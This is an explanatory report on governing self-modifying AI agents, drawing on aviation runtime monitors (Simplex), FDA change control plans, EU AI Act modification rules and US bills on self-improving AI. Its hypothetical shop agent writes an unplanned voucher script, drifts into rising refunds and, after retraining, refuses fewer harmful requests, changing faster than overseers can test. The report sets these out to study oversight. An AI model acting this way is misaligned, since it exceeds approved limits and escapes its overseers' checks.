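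In the 2000s, NASA fitted a modified F-15 with a neural network that kept learning during flight, to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 on flights that imitated a jammed tail surface. With the network learning, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch (nose up or down), but the pilots' corrections tended to set off a rolling oscillation. In other flights, NASA deliberately made the aircraft less stable, and learning improved its stability margins. However, the network kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so engineers couldn't treat any version as final and test it.

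In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for the Simplex approach. It first covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The standard describes how to "safely bound" the behaviour of an aircraft that contains functions too complex to certify by conventional means. A designer who follows it has to show that the monitor and the backup work, but doesn't have to prove the complex function correct.

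### Does an AI agent have a safe region and a fallback?

For payments it has both. The shop's gate on tool calls works like a very simple decision module. The state is the amount the agent has already paid to an account that day, the limit is €100, and the fallback is to refuse the payment. Refusing a payment immediately stops the total from rising, so the gate doesn't need the drone's safety margin and can let the total reach exactly €100.

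Most of an agent's work is harder to measure. Nobody can tell how close a reply is to being unfair, so the shop can't set a threshold for when an employee should take over.

Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and a monitor halts it after 6,000. Neither database is now complete, and a customer's refund may be recorded in only one of them. The shop could keep the old database running until the move is finished, but it has to plan this before the agent starts. An agent that does many kinds of work may need a different fallback for each kind, and perhaps for each stage of the work.

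The obvious fallback for self-modification is to restore the last approved version. This works well for weights, memory and tools if the shop keeps copies the agent can't change, but it doesn't bring back money the agent has paid out or messages it has sent.

New tools can also make the safe region wrong. If the drone got a new engine that let it dive at 30 metres per second, it would lose more height between checks and while pulling up. The switch at 150 metres would be too low, even though the decision module hadn't changed. An agent that gains access to a faster payment system causes the same problem for a monitor that checks the accounts hourly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers have characterised the region from which the backup can recover. They can work out that region for an aircraft from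 physics and flight tests, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate it for a general AI agent.

### Medical software: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. A maker that later changes a device in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness may have to apply again. Repeated applications are slow and expensive for software that improves through regular retraining. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review certain changes in advance, as part of the original application, so the maker can carry them out without a new application for each.

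The current guidance dates from August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

The guidance applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to ones already on sale, De Novo for new types with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest. It replaced a December 2024 version. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the December version had already widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise stayed close to the FDA's earlier draft.

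A program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans might have learned from two makes of scanner, and its plan might allow retraining on images from a third. Each new version would have to find at least 95 percent of the bleeds in 2,000 scans not used for training, and do at least as well as the approved version on the two original makes. The assessment might warn of more false alarms and explain how hospitals should watch for them. If the retrained program passed, the maker could release it. To add tumour detection, the maker would have to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover it. The guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission, and includes a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

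An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart, and its maker used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications. Such a plan suits this kind of product well because the software has a narrow job and heart specialists can judge whether the pictures are good enough for a diagnosis.

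The maker has to foresee the changes but not every way they could go wrong. The tests have to find the failures, so a weak test can let a bad update through. Small losses and chance errors also build up over many updates, as they do for the shop's agent. A plan should therefore require comparing each version with the one the FDA approved, and set stricter tests if it allows frequent updates.

The shop could write a similar plan for its agent's weekly retraining, because it knows when the retraining happens and can test the result before using it. A plan for tools would have to be limited to narrow types, such as the parcel look-up scripts on the gate's approved list, because a tester wouldn't know what to check if the plan covered "any tool that helps customers".

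### When European law treats a changed system as new

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety check and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the shop also used it to rank job applicants.

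The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives the example of a change of operating system, after which the system should count as a new one.

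CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the department only lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provided. This changes neither the code nor the training data, but it can change who gets an interview.

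Systems that keep learning have an exemption similar to the one the FDA's plans provide. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, since this may let them avoid a new assessment.

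The Act relies more on the provider than the FDA's system does. For recruitment, education and most other listed purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A provider of recruitment software decides which changes to plan for, subject to later enforcement, whereas the FDA reviews a maker's change plan before the maker can use it.

The exemption can also miss interactions between systems. CERRE describes a hospital with several high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The first vendor releases a pre-planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose an 80-year-old whom the old version rated as high-risk now counts as medium-risk. The alarm system will wait for worse readings before it alerts a nurse, because its designers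 tuned it to the old ratings. The hospital's care has changed even though neither system has necessarily had a substantial modification.

Small updates can add up, too. If monthly retraining lowers the share of older applicants on the shortlist by half a percentage point each time, the share falls by 12 points in two years, yet no single update looks substantial. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically examine whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, much like the long test that Moser and colleagues recommend as an occasional check on an agent's short ones. CERRE also warns against interpreting "substantial" so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. That concern is reasonable, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project, would benefit from a narrower interpretation.

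General-purpose agents fit the rules least well. The law requires comparing a changed system with its assessed version, but a general-purpose system usually has neither an assessment nor a single intended purpose. An AI office assistant might start comparing job applicants during a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE says the Act isn't well suited to this case. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

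Regulators also have to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a different model. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has proposed comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions. Another option is to measure the modification process. Comparing answers seems more reliable for agents like those Shao and colleagues tested, because ordinary training changed how often they refused harmful requests. But it works only if the questions cover the behaviour that changed.

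### Which European duties applied in December 2026

Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI did not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for those systems and their providers. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

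The duty to repeat an assessment after a substantial modification is in a different part of the Act, which the postponement doesn't mention, so it has probably applied since August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It can have little practical effect until the requirements themselves apply, because the assessment is meant to show that a system meets them. The July regulation also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online version of the Act does not yet include the amendments.

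The postponement also covers the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. An agent that stores its own decisions as examples can create such a loop. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, which is close to what Simplex provides.

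Systems in use before the new dates will mostly be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment system that went on sale in 2026 could remain outside the Act if it stayed the same, but might come under it in 2028 if its design kept changing. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither requires new approval each time an ordinary agent changes itself.

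### American proposals on self-improving AI

Several American politicians want to restrict self-improving AI directly. None of the proposals below was law in December 2026.

Congressman Ro Khanna plans a federal bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to CNBC coverage cited by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

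The effect of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend heavily on how the ban defined it. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) uses the term for a process in which an AI system proposes, makes, evaluates and adopts changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Banning only that would leave most current work at the large laboratories untouched, since people still supervise it, while banning every AI contribution to building AI would stop much of that work immediately.

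California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead limit how AI companies can use their models and computers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two main limits in *Analyzing SB 27*, both of which would take effect in April 2027. First, the largest developers could use only a certain percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research and development. Second, after changing a model's weights, they would have to wait for a set period before using it to automate that research. During the wait, they could still train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security work. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations.

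The waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it helped to build the next one. If the wait were 60 days and a laboratory changed the weights every week so that the model kept learning, the laboratory could never use that model for its research. But as described, the wait starts when the weights change, so new memories or tools wouldn't restart it, and a model could gain new abilities from its tools after the wait ended.

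Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses the bill in *RTFB* but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a similar bill, fearing that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

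### Limiting behaviour, changes or procedure

Simplex limits a system's behaviour, a change control plan limits the changes to it, and the AI Act mostly sets a procedure for people to follow after a change. The shop can compare these approaches by imagining each one applied to its agent, as if the agent were an aircraft, a medical device or a high-risk system.

| What happens | Limit on behaviour | Limit on changes | Required procedure |
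|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a script that issues vouchers | Stops excessive vouchers only if they count towards the limit | Holds the script back if the plan doesn't include it | Requires a new assessment if the provider didn't plan for the script and it affects compliance or purpose |
| Retraining makes the agent refuse fewer harmful requests | Does nothing until an action reaches the limit | Catches the decline if the plan tests refusals | May require nothing if the provider planned the retraining |
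| Refunds rise a little every week | Stops refunds at the cap but allows the rise below it | Catches the rise if the tests measure refunds against the approved version | May miss the rise unless somebody reviews the updates together |

Only the limit on behaviour works when nobody has noticed a change. The drone's decision module reacts to height alone, whatever has happened to the network. A change plan or a new assessment helps only if the responsible person knows there is something to test. The FDA can expect a manufacturer that releases a few updates a year to know when its system has changed, but an agent that stores a memory after every conversation may change itself hundreds of times a day. The shop would therefore have to approve memory updates as a group, limit what they can contain and regularly test their combined effect.
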